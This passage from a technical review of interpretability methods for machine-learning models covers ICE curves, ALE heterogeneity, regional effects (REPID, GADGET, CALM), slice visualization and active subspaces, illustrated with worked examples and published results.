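Heiß and colleagues conclude from these results that estimating curves on the training data is safe in practice and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a robust alternative, especially if the model may be overfitted. They had no theory for curves computed on the training data or by cross-validation, so this advice is based only on simulations with few features and two kinds of model. They also didn't study what happens when the data for the curve come from a different population than the training data. Some of their estimates were unstable.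 For ALE, the measured estimation variance occasionally exceeded the total variance, which should include it.

The advice on cross-validation also depends on what the curve is for. Heiß and colleagues count any distance from the true function as error, which suits an analyst studying the process behind the data. Someone who has to explain a particular model, such as one a bank uses, wants that model's own curve, including its mistakes. The plot should then show the effects of model bias and variance, and only the two estimation errors count as error. A cross-validated curve averages five other models, and for an overfitted learner it can look noticeably smoother than the curve of the model in use.

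## Recovering the local detail that an average hides

An average curve can be flat even when a model relies heavily on the feature. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, show this with three independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and the target

y = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + 10·x2·1[x3 ≥ 0] + noise

where 1[x3 ≥ 0] is 1 if x3 is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Raising x2 by one unit adds 5 to the expected target in half of the cases and subtracts 5 in the other half. When they fitted boosted trees to 1,000 such points, the PD curve for x2 was nearly flat. ALE would do no better here, since slopes of 5 and −5 average to zero in that calculation too.

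Heterogeneity is the amount by which a feature's effects in single cases differ from their average. It comes from interactions between features. Without interactions, a feature has the same effect in every case, and the average curve describes all of these effects exactly. A PD curve alone can't show whether the effects are all the same or whether large opposite effects cancel.

### One curve for each case

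Goldstein and colleagues address this by plotting the individual curves that PD averages. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the model's prediction for one case changes as a single feature varies across its range and the case's other features stay fixed. The PD curve is the mean of the ICE curves, so an ICE plot needs no predictions beyond those that PD already requires. In the example above, the ICE curves for x2 form a cross, with about half rising and half falling.

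In the worked example, f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, the ICE curve for x1 is a straight line with slope 1 + x2 and intercept x2²/2.

| Case's x2 | Slope of its ICE curve for x1 | Height at x1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |

The partial dependence (PD) slope of 1 is an average over all cases. For the about 16 percent of cases with x2 below −1, the prediction falls as x1 rises.

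ICE curves that start at different heights can overlap, which makes their slopes hard to compare. A centred ICE plot shifts each curve by subtracting its value at a chosen point, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature. Centring the worked example at x1 = −2 makes every line start at zero. At x1 = 2, the line for x2 = −2 is then at −4, the line for x2 = 2 at 12, and the PD line at 4.

A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve instead of its height. Without interactions, the slope curves coincide. Their standard deviation at each value of the feature therefore shows where interactions occur. For x1 in the worked example, the slope curves are horizontal lines at 1 + x2, with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. For x3 in the three-feature example, Goldstein and colleagues found nearly all of the variation at x3 values between −0.025 and 0.025, around the threshold where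 the effect of x2 changes sign.

They also applied the three plots to a random forest that predicts median home values in Boston census tracts. The PD for the average age of the homes was almost flat. The centred curves spread apart by up to 14 percent of the range of home values, and the derivative plot showed that this happened only above an age of about 60. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested a reason for the spread, because predicted values tended to rise with age in tracts where homes have many rooms and to fall in the others.

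One clinical example used data from 156 patients with depression who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average predicted difference between the treatments was about zero, but for individual patients it ranged from −3 to +3 points on a standard depression scale, almost 20 percent of the observed range. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

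The model may have learned such a pattern from noise. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for this. The analyst fits an additive model, in which the feature has no interactions, and makes 19 artificial data sets by adding reshuffled residuals to that model's predictions. The analyst then runs the original learning algorithm on each artificial data set and shows a viewer the 19 resulting ICE plots mixed with the real one. A viewer who picks out the real plot has found an interaction at the 5 percent significance level. The real plot for the depression trial was easy to identify. For a neural network that predicted the quality of white wines, the real plot for acidity (pH) was easy to confuse with an artificial one.

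### Where ICE curves leave the data

Each ICE curve contains only one observed combination of features, and the rest is hypothetical. In the worked example, a case with x2 = −2 typically has an x1 between about −2.7 and −0.9, so the data support only about 30 percent of its line on a plot that runs from −3 to 3. A PD curve has the same problem, but on an ICE plot the analyst can at least make it visible by putting a dot on each curve at the case's real value.

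Goldstein and colleagues tested the dots on simulated data with no cases in which x1 and x2 were both positive. A random forest's ICE curves for cases with positive x2 still rose steadily as x1 increased above zero, but no dots lay on that part of the curves. The same check changes how the wine model should be interpreted. For many wines low in alcohol, the predicted score fell and then rose as pH increased, but no such wines lay on the rising part.

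Overplotting is also a problem. With 5,000 wines, the figure could show only a fraction of the curves. A random sample shows the general pattern well enough, but a group that makes up 1 percent of the cases contributes about one line to a sample of 100, and a reader will probably mistake that line for an outlier. Several methods therefore summarise the curves or the local slopes in more detail than a single line can show, without drawing thousands of lines.

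### A band of spread around ALE

*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) keeps the single ALE curve and adds a measure of heterogeneity. It computes the model's slope at each case's actual feature values, without moving any case away from the data. The upper panel of its plot shows the ALE curve with a band around it. For each bin (an interval of the feature), the lower panel shows the mean and standard deviation of the slopes, and a violin plot whose width shows how common each slope is.

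In the worked example, the slopes for x1 have a standard deviation of 0.44 among cases with the same x1, compared with 1 among the ICE curves. The variance of the slopes over all cases is 1, of which 0.81 comes from differences between cases with different values of x1. The ALE curve already shows that part as its bend, so only the remaining 0.19 counts as heterogeneity. A narrow band around an ALE curve and a wide fan of ICE curves can therefore describe the same model.

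The bins affect the estimate. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the variance measured in a bin equals the true average variance plus a term for how much the mean slope changes across the bin. In the worked example, a bin two units wide adds 0.27 to the true 0.19 if the cases are evenly spread, which raises the standard deviation from 0.44 to 0.68. Narrow bins avoid this error but contain few cases. RHALE therefore chooses the bin edges that minimise

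Σₖ τₖ · sₖ² · wₖ

where wₖ is the width of bin k, sₖ² is the measured variance of its slopes, and τₖ is a discount of up to 20 percent that grows with the share of cases in the bin. Each bin must also hold at least a twentieth of the cases. The result is wide bins where the slopes are steady and narrow ones where they change. Because the method takes derivatives, it suits neural networks better than tree models, whose surfaces are flat almost everywhere and change in jumps.

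In a simulation with 500 points and a function made of five straight pieces, the automatic bins gave more accurate slopes and spreads than any number of equal bins, averaged over 30 runs. On a smooth function they came close to the best equal bins. The same held for a neural network trained on California house prices, where Gkolemis and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 cases and used the full training set of 15,639 as the reference. This is useful because an analyst doesn't know in advance which number of equal bins is best.

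The RHALE paper's comparison with ICE is less convincing. It uses a function that changes form when x1 + x2 passes 1/2, with data in which x2 almost equals x1. The paper treats the varied ICE curves for x1 as errors, on the grounds that x1 has no interactions. But the point at which the effect of x1 changes depends on x2, so the two features do interact. The ICE curves correctly show this interaction in regions without data, while RHALE describes the function where the data lie.

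The band in the upper panel also needs care, because its width depends on the number of bins. The width is the square root of the sum of wₖ²·sₖ² over the bins so far, which treats the slopes in successive bins as unrelated. If the spread of slopes is constant, dividing one bin into 20 equal ones makes the band at the far end about 4.5 times narrower, although the model is the same. The standard deviations in the lower panel do not have this defect. Neither panel lets a reader follow the same cases from bin to bin, as Gkolemis and colleagues acknowledge, and neither identifies the feature responsible for the spread.

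### Grouping similar curves

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) clusters whole ICE curves of a feature by the similarity of their slopes and draws one average curve per group next to the PD curve. For each group, a single-split decision tree then finds the condition, such as "not a working day", that best separates its members from all other cases. VINE merges two groups if their conditions use the same feature and direction and their thresholds differ by no more than 5 percent of the plotted feature's range.

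On the bicycle rental data, VINE showed that the rush-hour peaks in the PD for hour of day largely disappear on weekends and holidays. It also revealed a mistake in the set-up. One group for the month feature consisted of spring cases whose ICE curves ran from July to December, a combination that can't occur.

Britton tested VINE on three data sets, each with one boosted tree model. The features in VINE's conditions were among the three strongest interaction partners 60 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 23 to 30 percent for features chosen at random. Partners were ranked by the H-statistic, which measures how far a two-feature PD departs from the sum of its one-feature PDs. A second test reconstructed the model's predictions by reading one value from each feature's plot and adding the values up. VINE's curves came closer to the model's predictions than PD on all three data sets, and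 closer than ICE on two.

A case's own ICE curves do worse than group averages, which seems odd. Britton suspects that averaging removes instabilities in the curves, but double counting may be a simpler explanation. In the worked example, the centred ICE curves for x1 and x2 each include the term x1·x2, so their sum includes it twice.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) object in *REPID* that VINE looks for conditions only after forming the groups. The conditions can overlap, a group may have no simple description, and the analyst has to choose the number of clusters. In their test with a random forest, two clusters divided the curves sensibly. When they asked for five, VINE merged these into three, and two of the three still mixed curves of different shapes.

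### Splitting the feature space where the curves disagree

REPID reverses the order and searches directly for conditions that make the curves agree. For each case i, let cᵢ(v) be its ICE curve minus that curve's own mean over the grid. This removes differences in height, so only differences in shape remain. The heterogeneity of a group G is

R(G) = Σₖ Σᵢ∈G (cᵢ(vₖ) − c̄(vₖ))²

where vₖ runs over the grid values of the plotted feature and c̄ is the group's average curve. For every other feature j and every threshold t, the algorithm divides the group into cases with xⱼ ≤ t and cases with xⱼ > t, and it chooses the j and t that minimise

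R(left) + R(right)

The method then repeats the search inside each part. The PD curve within a final region is called a regional effect. Herbinger and colleagues prove that R depends only on interactions with the plotted feature, so a strong separate effect of another feature can't cause a split.

For x1 in the worked example, with a grid centred on zero, cᵢ(v) is (1 + x2)·v. R is therefore proportional to the variance of the slopes, which is 1 before any split. Cutting at x2 = 0 gives two regions:

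| Region | Average slope for x1 | Variance of slopes |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x2 ≤ 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| x2 > 0 | 1.80 | 0.36 |

One split removes 64 percent of the heterogeneity. Splitting each region again, near x2 = −1 and x2 = 1, gives average slopes of −0.51, 0.55, 1.45 and 2.51 and lowers the variance to 0.12. Eight regions would lower it to about 0.035. The falling curves appear only after the second round of splits, because after the first, the region with x2 ≤ 0 still has a positive average slope.

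A smooth interaction like x1·x2 needs many more regions than an abrupt one. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, trained a neural network on a target whose slope in x1 is 3 when x3 is positive and −3 otherwise. A single split at x3 = −0.003 removed 98.6 percent of the heterogeneity of x1. Interactions in real models tend to fall between the two. For a random forest that predicted survival on the Titanic, up to three levels of splits, mainly on sex, passenger class and fare, removed 64 percent of the heterogeneity in the effect of age. Among men in the lower and middle classes, predicted survival fell steeply from birth until age 20 to 30. In a corresponding analysis of a diabetes model, the splits removed only 49 percent.

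REPID builds a separate tree for each plotted feature, so the regions usually differ from one plot to the next. GADGET (Herbinger et al., 2023) finds one set of regions for several features by summing R over all of them before choosing a split. It can also measure heterogeneity with local slopes, as in ALE, or with Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features.

The choice matters when features are correlated. The sum in R gives every grid value equal weight, including those where an ICE curve extrapolates beyond the data. So correlation between the plotted feature and the others doesn't affect REPID's splits, which Herbinger and colleagues count as an advantage, but the splits can depend on extrapolated predictions. In the worked example, the regional PD for x2 > 0 has slope 1.80 even at x1 = −2, where almost no case has a positive x2. With local slopes, the cut at x2 =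 0 lowers the variance only from 0.19 to about 0.13, because at most values of x1 nearly all the cases were already on one side of the cut. When Herbinger and colleagues made x1 and x3 strongly correlated in their neural network example, the ICE curves extrapolated, but GADGET with ALE still split on x3 at roughly the right place.

### How reliable the splits are

In simulations with a correctly specified linear model, Herbinger and colleagues compared REPID's measure of interaction strength with three others. They changed the size of the separate effects or the correlation between features, and checked whether each measure still ranked the interactions correctly. REPID ranked them correctly in all three altered settings. Two other measures, one based on PD curves and one on Shapley values, each failed once, and the H-statistic failed every time. The H-statistic divides by the total variation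 of the two-feature PD, so it rises when a feature's separate effect shrinks, even if the interaction stays the same.

Decision trees are known to be unstable because a small change in the data can alter an early split and everything below it. In 30 repetitions of a more complex simulation with four kinds of model, REPID always made its first split on the same feature. Lower splits varied more. With XGBoost models, the most frequent feature at the second level was chosen 63 percent of the time in one branch and 77 percent in the other. Some of this variation may arise because the models learned different interactions in different repetitions.

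A tree can also split on an interaction that the model learned by chance. Herbinger and colleagues (2023) propose a test that shuffles the target, refits the model, and measures the heterogeneity that remains. Shuffling destroys every true relation between the features and the target but preserves the correlations between features. Repeating this shows how much heterogeneity noise and correlation produce by themselves, and GADGET then considers only features whose heterogeneity exceeds that level. The drawback is that each shuffle requires a new model fit.

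The stopping rule involves a similar compromise, because deeper trees capture weaker interactions but produce more plots. Ten features plotted in each of eight shared regions require 80 curves, and few readers will compare them all.

### Predictive models built from regional effects

Regional effects can also serve as the model itself. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, which extends the generalized additive model (GAM), a sum of one curve per feature. CALM gives each feature several curves and uses simple conditions on the other features to select one:

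prediction = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ,ᵣ(xⱼ)

where β₀ is a constant and r is the region that the case's other features place it in. For classification, the sum gives log-odds. Training begins with an accurate black-box model, by default XGBoost. A tree like REPID's then proposes regions for each feature with above-average heterogeneity. Since an interaction between two features leads both of their trees to split, CALM keeps a tree only if it improves the reconstruction of the black-box model's predictions, which avoids counting the interaction twice. Finally, it fits the curves to the data.

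For bicycle rentals, the resulting plot for hour of day has one curve for working days and one for days off. At 8 a.m., the working-day curve adds 246 rentals to the prediction, while the day-off curve subtracts 122.

On 24 data sets, CALM was more accurate than a boosted GAM on 11 and level with it on 13. It was more accurate than a GAM with added two-feature surfaces on one data set, level with it on 12 and less accurate on 11. Where XGBoost outperformed the plain GAM, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap with about eight extra curves, while the other GAM used about 15 surfaces. Regional curves recover a useful part of what a GAM misses, but on many data sets a few regions are too coarse to capture the interactions.

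CALM's structure was fairly stable across fits to five overlapping subsets of the data. For 77 percent of the features, all five fits agreed on whether to split, and for 71 percent they agreed on the features used throughout the tree. These figures include features that no fit split, so they probably overstate the stability of the trees that exist. When a condition recurred in at least three fits, its threshold typically varied by only 0.08 standard deviations.

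Splitting also introduces jumps. If a model of the worked example used the two regional lines for x1, its prediction at x1 = 2 would jump by 3.2 as x2 crossed zero, whereas f changes smoothly there. The curve for x2 would not show the jump, because the jump is part of the effect of x1. CALM marks such places with dotted lines. In the bicycle model, moving the hour from 6 to 7 a.m. also switches the curves for temperature and year, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals to the change that the hour curve shows.

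In a user study, 25 participants answered questions about the effect of the hour in a bicycle model. They answered 54 percent correctly with CALM's curves and 34 percent with a main curve and heat maps. The study did not balance the order of the two conditions, so practice may account for part of the difference.

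## Slicing the surface at chosen points

Each regional curve averages predictions over a group of cases. A slice instead holds all but one or two features at a section point, so each point on it is the prediction for one fully specified case, with no averaging. However, the plot covers only a single line or plane through a space of many dimensions. Its usefulness depends on where the analyst places it and whether any data lie nearby.

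An ICE curve is a slice whose section point is a real case, as Hurley notes. Drawing one slice at a time leaves room to show which data support it.

### A curve with its nearby data

O’Connell, Hurley and Domijan (2017), in *Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models*, observe that usually no data lie exactly on a slice, so their software, condvis, adds the cases close to it. Its successor, condvis2, is an R package that works with any model that returns predictions. Hurley, O’Connell and Domijan (2021), in *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, explain how condvis2 selects the cases.

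The package divides the features into section features, which vary along the axes of the plot, and conditioning features, which are fixed at the section point u. It scales each numerical feature to a standard deviation of 1, then computes a distance d between u and each case's conditioning features. By default, d is the largest difference in any single feature, so the cases within a given distance lie in a box around u, or in a ball if the user chooses Euclidean distance. Under both measures, a case that differs from u in any categorical feature counts as infinitely far away. If that rule leaves the plot empty, the user can switch to Gower distance, which adds up the numerical differences, each divided by the feature's range, and adds 1 for each categorical feature that doesn't match.

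The distance then becomes a similarity score:

s = max(0, 1 − d/σ)

The threshold σ is 1 by default, and the user can change it with a slider. A case exactly at the section point scores 1, a case half a threshold away scores 0.5, and a case beyond the threshold scores 0 and does not appear. condvis2 sorts the non-zero scores into bins of equal width. It draws cases in the top bin in full colour and fades those in lower bins progressively towards white. On a heat map, where pale points would be hard to see, it shrinks the lower-scoring points instead.

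These scores affect only how the data are displayed. The curve shows the model's exact prediction at u, even if no case lies near u.

In the worked example, f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, the slice along x1 is flat at 0.5 for x2 = −1 and follows the line 0.5 + 2·x1 for x2 = 1. Both lines run across the whole plot, but the data support the sloping line only from about x1 = 0 to x1 = 1.8 and the flat line only from about x1 = −1.8 to x1 = 0. The range for the sloping line follows from the cases with x2 = 1, where x1 has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44.

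The parts of the two lines that are supported by data barely overlap along the x1 axis. At x1 = 1 the slices differ by 2, which shows the interaction clearly, but the flat line's prediction there is an extrapolation. When features are strongly correlated, comparing two slices at the same point on the axis often means comparing a prediction supported by data with one that isn't.

### Reading the points beside the curve

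The visible cases are near the section point but not necessarily at it, and their heights reflect their own values of the conditioning features. Suppose that the target in the worked example equals f without noise. A case at (1.35, 1.5) has a target of 4.5, while the slice at x2 = 1 has a height of 3.2 at x1 = 1.35. A case at (0.45, 0.5) has a target of 0.8, while the slice has a height of 1.4 at x1 = 0.45. With σ = 1, both cases have a similarity of 0.5. The points around the slice therefore rise more steeply than the line, and a reader could mistake this for a bad fit even though the model is perfect.

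Hurley ran into the same problem with the random forest for the Massachusetts trail. In a slice for dry days with a low of 32°F, most of the points at highs below 60°F lay under the curve, which suggested that the forest predicted too many visitors. But the points were pale, and moving the section point showed that they were days with some rain. Lowering σ removes such points but leaves fewer cases on the plot.

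The R package visreg avoids the mismatch by drawing partial residuals. It plots each case at the height of the slice for that case's value of the section feature, plus the model's error for that case. This hides the lack of data. In the noiseless example every error is zero, so all the cases would sit exactly on the slice for x2 = 1, even those with x1 = −2, whose actual x2 is about −1.8. For the trail forest, partial residuals at three different section points suggested that the curve was biased below 60°F, but Hurley found that this was incorrect.

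Plotting nearby cases is most useful for showing where a model's predictions have little or no data to support them. O'Connell and colleagues fitted a support vector machine to data on children's lung function, with sex, age, height and smoking as features. In the raw data, smokers have better lung function than non-smokers. In a slice at age 14 and a height of 67 inches, the model predicts slightly lower lung function for smokers, and cases from both groups support this prediction. In a slice for girls aged 6 with a height of 55 inches, the model predicts better lung function for smokers, but the plot shows no smokers near that section point. Without the plotted cases, the two slices would look equally trustworthy.

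To help users avoid empty regions, condvis shows the conditioning features in small plots beside the slice, and the user clicks on these plots to set the section point. The software pairs features whose joint plot reveals the most empty space, measured by dividing the area of the data's convex hull by the area of the rectangle around it. A low ratio means that two separate histograms would hide combinations that never occur. The plots reveal only gaps that are visible in two features at a time, so a section point can lie inside the data in every plot and still be a combination of three or more features that no case comes close to.

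### How to choose section points

With many conditioning features, clicking on arbitrary values mostly leads to empty slices. condvis2 can therefore compute a sequence of section points for the user to step through. Several of its methods look for places with data:

- Random selection takes the conditioning features of randomly chosen cases.
- k-means clustering divides the cases into k groups around their averages, and each average becomes a section point.
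- k-medoids clustering is similar, but the centre of each group is a real case, so every slice has at least one case on it.

The clusters are used here only to spread the section points over the regions where cases lie, so they don't need to be real groups in the data. condvis2 then orders the points to keep the path between them short, and it can add intermediate steps so that the curve changes gradually.

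Other sequences help find problems with the models. One visits the cases with the largest errors, or the misclassified cases if the model is a classifier. Another visits the cases on which two or more models disagree most. Hurley and colleagues used the first sequence on a random forest and a decision tree fitted to 399 training cases from a glaucoma data set. The forest classified every training case correctly and the tree misclassified 20. In slices along the two most important features, the two models had similar class regions wherever there were data. The tree's errors were concentrated in one area, where the forest's probability surface was jagged. The forest's perfect training score in that area probably reflects overfitting more than a better model of the disease, although the forest also made only two errors on 100 test cases, while the tree made six.

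*Sliceplorer* (Torsney-Weir, Sedlmair and Möller, 2017) spreads section points evenly over the input space without using data. It places them with a Sobol sequence, a standard method for filling a space with few points, and overlays all the resulting curves in one plot per feature. Pointing at a curve highlights the curves through the same section point in the other plots, and clustering separates curves of different shapes. Ten features need ten plots, whereas the older method HyperSlice, which draws a two-dimensional slice for every pair of features, needs 45.

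Even coverage suits a function whose inputs can take any combination of values, such as a computer simulation. It is a poor choice for a model trained on correlated features, because most of the section points would lie away from the data.

### How many cases a slice contains

Hurley and colleagues tested their three data-seeking methods on two real data sets (house sales in Ames, Iowa, and decathlon results) and two simulated ones with independent features. Each had 2,000 rows and 15 numerical features. For each method they computed 30 slices with σ = 1 and the default distance, and counted the cases visible in each slice.

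| Average visible cases per slice | Random cases | k-means | k-medoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames housing | 16.0 | 33.6 | 25.4 |
| Decathlon | 8.2 | 23.3 | 22.4 |
| Simulated, normal | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Simulated, uniform | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

On the housing data, k-means slices contain an average of 33.6 cases, about twice as many as random slices but only 1.7 percent of the data. These cases are not very close to the section point. In the random slices, one of the 16 visible houses is the section point itself. The similarity scores of the other 15 add up to about 3.3, or 0.22 each, so on average these houses differ from the section point by almost 0.8 standard deviations in their least similar feature.

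In the simulated normal data, where the features are uncorrelated, a random slice contains one case on average, which is the section point itself. This is expected, because two independent draws from a standard normal distribution lie within 1 of each other with a probability of 0.52. The probability that two cases are this close in all 15 features is 0.52 to the power of 15, or about 1 in 18,000, so 2,000 cases yield about 0.1 neighbours. Each additional independent feature roughly halves the number of neighbours, so an analyst would need almost twice as much data to make up for it.

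The slices come near a much larger share of cases in real data than in simulated data because real data are clumpy, as Hurley and colleagues put it. Correlated features confine the cases to a small part of the space, and the section points come from that part. High dimension is therefore less of an obstacle than the simulated data suggest, but still a serious one. On both real data sets, the 30 slices chosen by the clustering methods together came near only a little over a quarter of the cases.

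Widening σ brings in more cases, but they resemble the section point less. The alternative is to leave unimportant features out of the distance. In the worked example with 1,000 cases, a slice at x2 = 1 with σ = 0.2 contains about 97 cases if the distance uses only x2. If it also includes the dummy features x3 and x4, both zero at the section point, about two cases remain. Leaving out x3 and x4 is harmless because f does not depend on them.

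In practice, an analyst has to guess which features are unimportant. Hurley and colleagues recommend omitting these features for data with more than about 30 features, but they warn that condvis2 then keeps the omitted ones at their initial values throughout, because the model still needs a value for each. If an omitted feature does matter, the curve describes only cases with its initial value, while the points beside the curve can have any value of that feature.

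### Exact predictions and what they leave open

Slices can show structure that an average hides. Hurley and colleagues fitted a random forest to a daily version of the bicycle rental data and drew heat maps of predicted rentals against temperature and humidity. In spring 2011, predicted rentals depended mainly on temperature. In spring 2012 they were higher overall, especially on warm days, and in autumn 2012 high humidity reduced them. The joint effect of temperature and humidity changes over time, so at least three features interact. The two-feature PD plot can't show this because it averages over seasons and years.

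The slices also helped to produce a better model by suggesting a generalized additive model with a joint term for temperature and humidity and an interaction between temperature and season. On test data, its root mean squared error was 670 rentals a day, compared with 748 for the forest. On training data, the forest had the lower error, 438 compared with 573. The additive model is also easier to explain, though one data set isn't enough to establish that exploring slices usually improves a model.

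Exact slices can still fit a wrong picture of the model. The worked example's slices at x2 = −1 and x2 = 1 both have a height of 0.5 at x1 = 0. An analyst who saw only these two could conclude that the model is 0.5 + x1 + x1·x2, which matches both slices exactly but lacks the term x2²/2. At x2 = 3, this formula is off by 4 for every x1. A third slice, at x2 = 0 or x2 = 2, would reveal the mistake, but with ten features nobody can check every combination of conditioning values.

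An average over all cases has the opposite weakness, because it may not match any of them. Hurley and colleagues suggest a compromise that condvis2 does not yet offer. The plot would show the average prediction over the cases near the section point, perhaps weighted by similarity, instead of the prediction at the point itself. This local version of partial dependence would be less sensitive to where the section point is placed, but it would no longer be exact for any case.

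### Slices through class regions

The slices so far have original features as their axes, but a slice's two axes can also be weighted combinations of features. *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data* (2019) replaces the projections of a grand tour with such slices. Each slice contains the points whose perpendicular distance from its plane is less than a thickness h. The plane passes through the mean of the data unless the user moves it.

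For a classifier, the analyst samples and colours feature vectors as Wickham and colleagues do, but plots only those inside the slice. This brings back the problem of empty slices. Laa, Cook and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Hole or Grain?* that, for points spread evenly through a ball and h equal to a tenth of its radius, a slice through the centre contains about 15 percent of the points in three dimensions, 2 percent in four and 0.2 percent in five. In moderate dimensions this is easy to fix, because the analyst can sample more points from the model without collecting more data.

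A slice can miss a class that the model predicts elsewhere. Laa and colleagues trained a support vector machine to identify the growing area of Italian olive oils from four fatty acids. The model did not predict West Liguria anywhere in a slice through the centre along palmitoleic and stearic acid. A slice along linoleic and arachidic acid showed a West Liguria region with a curved boundary.

They automate the search for informative slices by deleting the sampled points of one predicted class, which leaves a hole in the sample, and then looking for the slice in which the hole is most visible. The method divides the plane into bins and computes

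I = Σₖ [cₖ − sₖ]

where sₖ is the share of the points inside the slice that fall in bin k, and cₖ is the corresponding share for the points outside it. The shares are adjusted for the different shapes of the two distributions, and the sum includes only differences larger than the expected sampling noise. Starting from the slice without West Liguria, the search found one in which the class covers a large area behind a nearly straight boundary. The straight boundary in this slice and the curved one along linoleic and arachidic acid belong to the same model, so neither describes the boundary's shape in general.

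*New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours* (Laa, Aumann and colleagues, 2022) describes how a user can rotate the slicing plane by hand. Dragging a feature's axis changes how much that feature contributes to the plane, and the software keeps the plane's two directions at right angles. The user can also change the slice's thickness or shift its centre along a feature without rotating the plane.

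One example compares a random forest with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which separates classes with flat boundaries, using four body measurements of penguins from three species, Adelie, Chinstrap and Gentoo. The slices show both models' predictions on a dense grid. The first slice went through the centre of the data along a plane to which bill depth did not contribute, and the Gentoo and Chinstrap regions overlapped in it. A model assigns only one class to each feature vector, so the overlap came from the thickness of the slice, which included grid points with different bill depths. Rotating the plane so that bill depth contributed to it mostly removed the overlap. The boundary between Adelie and Chinstrap was then very similar in both models, but the forest put the boundary between Chinstrap and Gentoo close to the Chinstrap penguins, whereas LDA put it about halfway between the groups.

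Laa and colleagues then returned to the original plane and shifted the slice by 1.5 standard deviations of bill depth in each direction. For deep bills, the two models nearly agreed. For shallow bills, LDA predicted Gentoo almost everywhere, while the forest predicted all three species in different regions. A thicker slice through the real data showed mainly Gentoo penguins there, so the forest's Adelie and Chinstrap regions lie largely where there are no data. Comparing the two models' accuracy on real penguins would therefore reveal little about this difference.

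### Cross-sections of image classifiers

An image classifier takes thousands of pixel brightness values as features, so a slice along one or two of them would show almost nothing. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) slice along directions that change many pixels at once. They studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using 100 correctly classified test images, ten from each class.

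For each image, an optimiser searches for the smallest change that makes the network predict a different class. It then searches for the smallest such change at right angles to those already found, repeating this for up to 50 directions. These directions span a subspace centred on the image. Paiton and colleagues also draw 100 random directions within the subspace and locate the boundary along each by repeatedly halving an interval.

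The plotted plane passes through three points: the image itself, the boundary point along one of the 50 directions, and the farthest boundary point among the random directions. The first of these directions is the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is the part of the direction to the farthest point that is perpendicular to the horizontal axis. Because the plane is a flat piece of the input space, distances on the plot are true distances, whereas a decision map usually distorts them. Shading marks where pixel values would fall outside their permitted range.

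The boundary was close to the images in many directions. For a network with ordinary training, changes of length 0.25 along the first direction reduced accuracy from 95 percent to 2 percent, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changes of the same length along the tenth direction reduced it to 10 percent. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly but more and more slowly as the subspace gained dimensions, and the boundary was usually close between the 50 directions too. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a network, are isolated points or lie behind sharp spikes in the boundary.

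Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from such altered images, moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. The corresponding accuracies were 80 percent along the first direction and, along the tenth, 91 percent, the same as without any change. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the choice between two network architectures did.

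These distances describe directions that the search picks because the boundary is near, and 50 directions are less than 2 percent of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Paiton and colleagues also left out boundary points outside the permitted pixel range, which for the ordinary network removed up to 60 percent of the random directions in some subspaces. The omitted points are probably the more distant ones, so the average distances may be too short. The planes in the plots are also unusual because each passes through the farthest boundary point in its sample.

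Curvature measurements for 50 of the images showed that, at every boundary point examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Two exact cross-sections through the same point can therefore show opposite curves, which neither would reveal alone. The boundary also bent more strongly within the subspaces found by the search than within random ones, so slicing the same network along random directions would show a flatter boundary.

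## Projecting onto the directions that matter to the prediction

Unlike a slice, a projection lets all the features vary at once. PCA projects the cases onto weighted sums of the features, computed without regard to the model. If an analyst instead chooses the sums by their effect on the prediction, a single scatterplot can summarise a prediction surface over many features, and for some models the plot loses no information about that surface.

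### Models that depend on one or two weighted sums

A ridge function computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a curve g:

f(x) = g(a1·x1 + a2·x2 + … + ad·xd)

Logistic regression predicts a probability that is an S-shaped function of one weighted sum of the features. A plot of the probability against that sum is therefore a single curve without scatter, however many features the model has. If a model's prediction depends only on two weighted sums, a surface plotted over those two sums shows it completely.

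*Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) gives the example exp(0.7·x1 + 0.3·x2). The function is constant along the direction (0.3, −0.7), so rotating the axes turns it into a function of one variable. Ranking the original features would not reveal this, even though a standard variance-based measure correctly puts x1 (0.19) ahead of x2 (0.04).

A model's gradient at a point is the list of its slopes in each feature. For a ridge function, every non-zero gradient points along the weights a, so one gradient is enough to find them. Most models are not exact ridge functions, so their gradients point in different directions at different places. Averaging these gradients would let opposite slopes cancel, as they do in a PD curve, so active subspace methods average products of slopes instead.

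### Active subspaces

An active subspace is the line, plane or larger space spanned by the directions in which the prediction changes most on average. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the features on comparable scales and draw cases from the feature distribution.
2. Compute the gradient at each case.
3. Form the outer product of each gradient with itself, a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the slope in feature j times the slope in feature k. Average these matrices over the cases to get a matrix C.
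4. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of C. Each eigenvalue is the model's mean squared slope along its eigenvector.
5. Plot each case's prediction against its weighted sum along the leading eigenvector. If the second eigenvalue is also large, use the first two eigenvectors as axes and show the prediction by colour.

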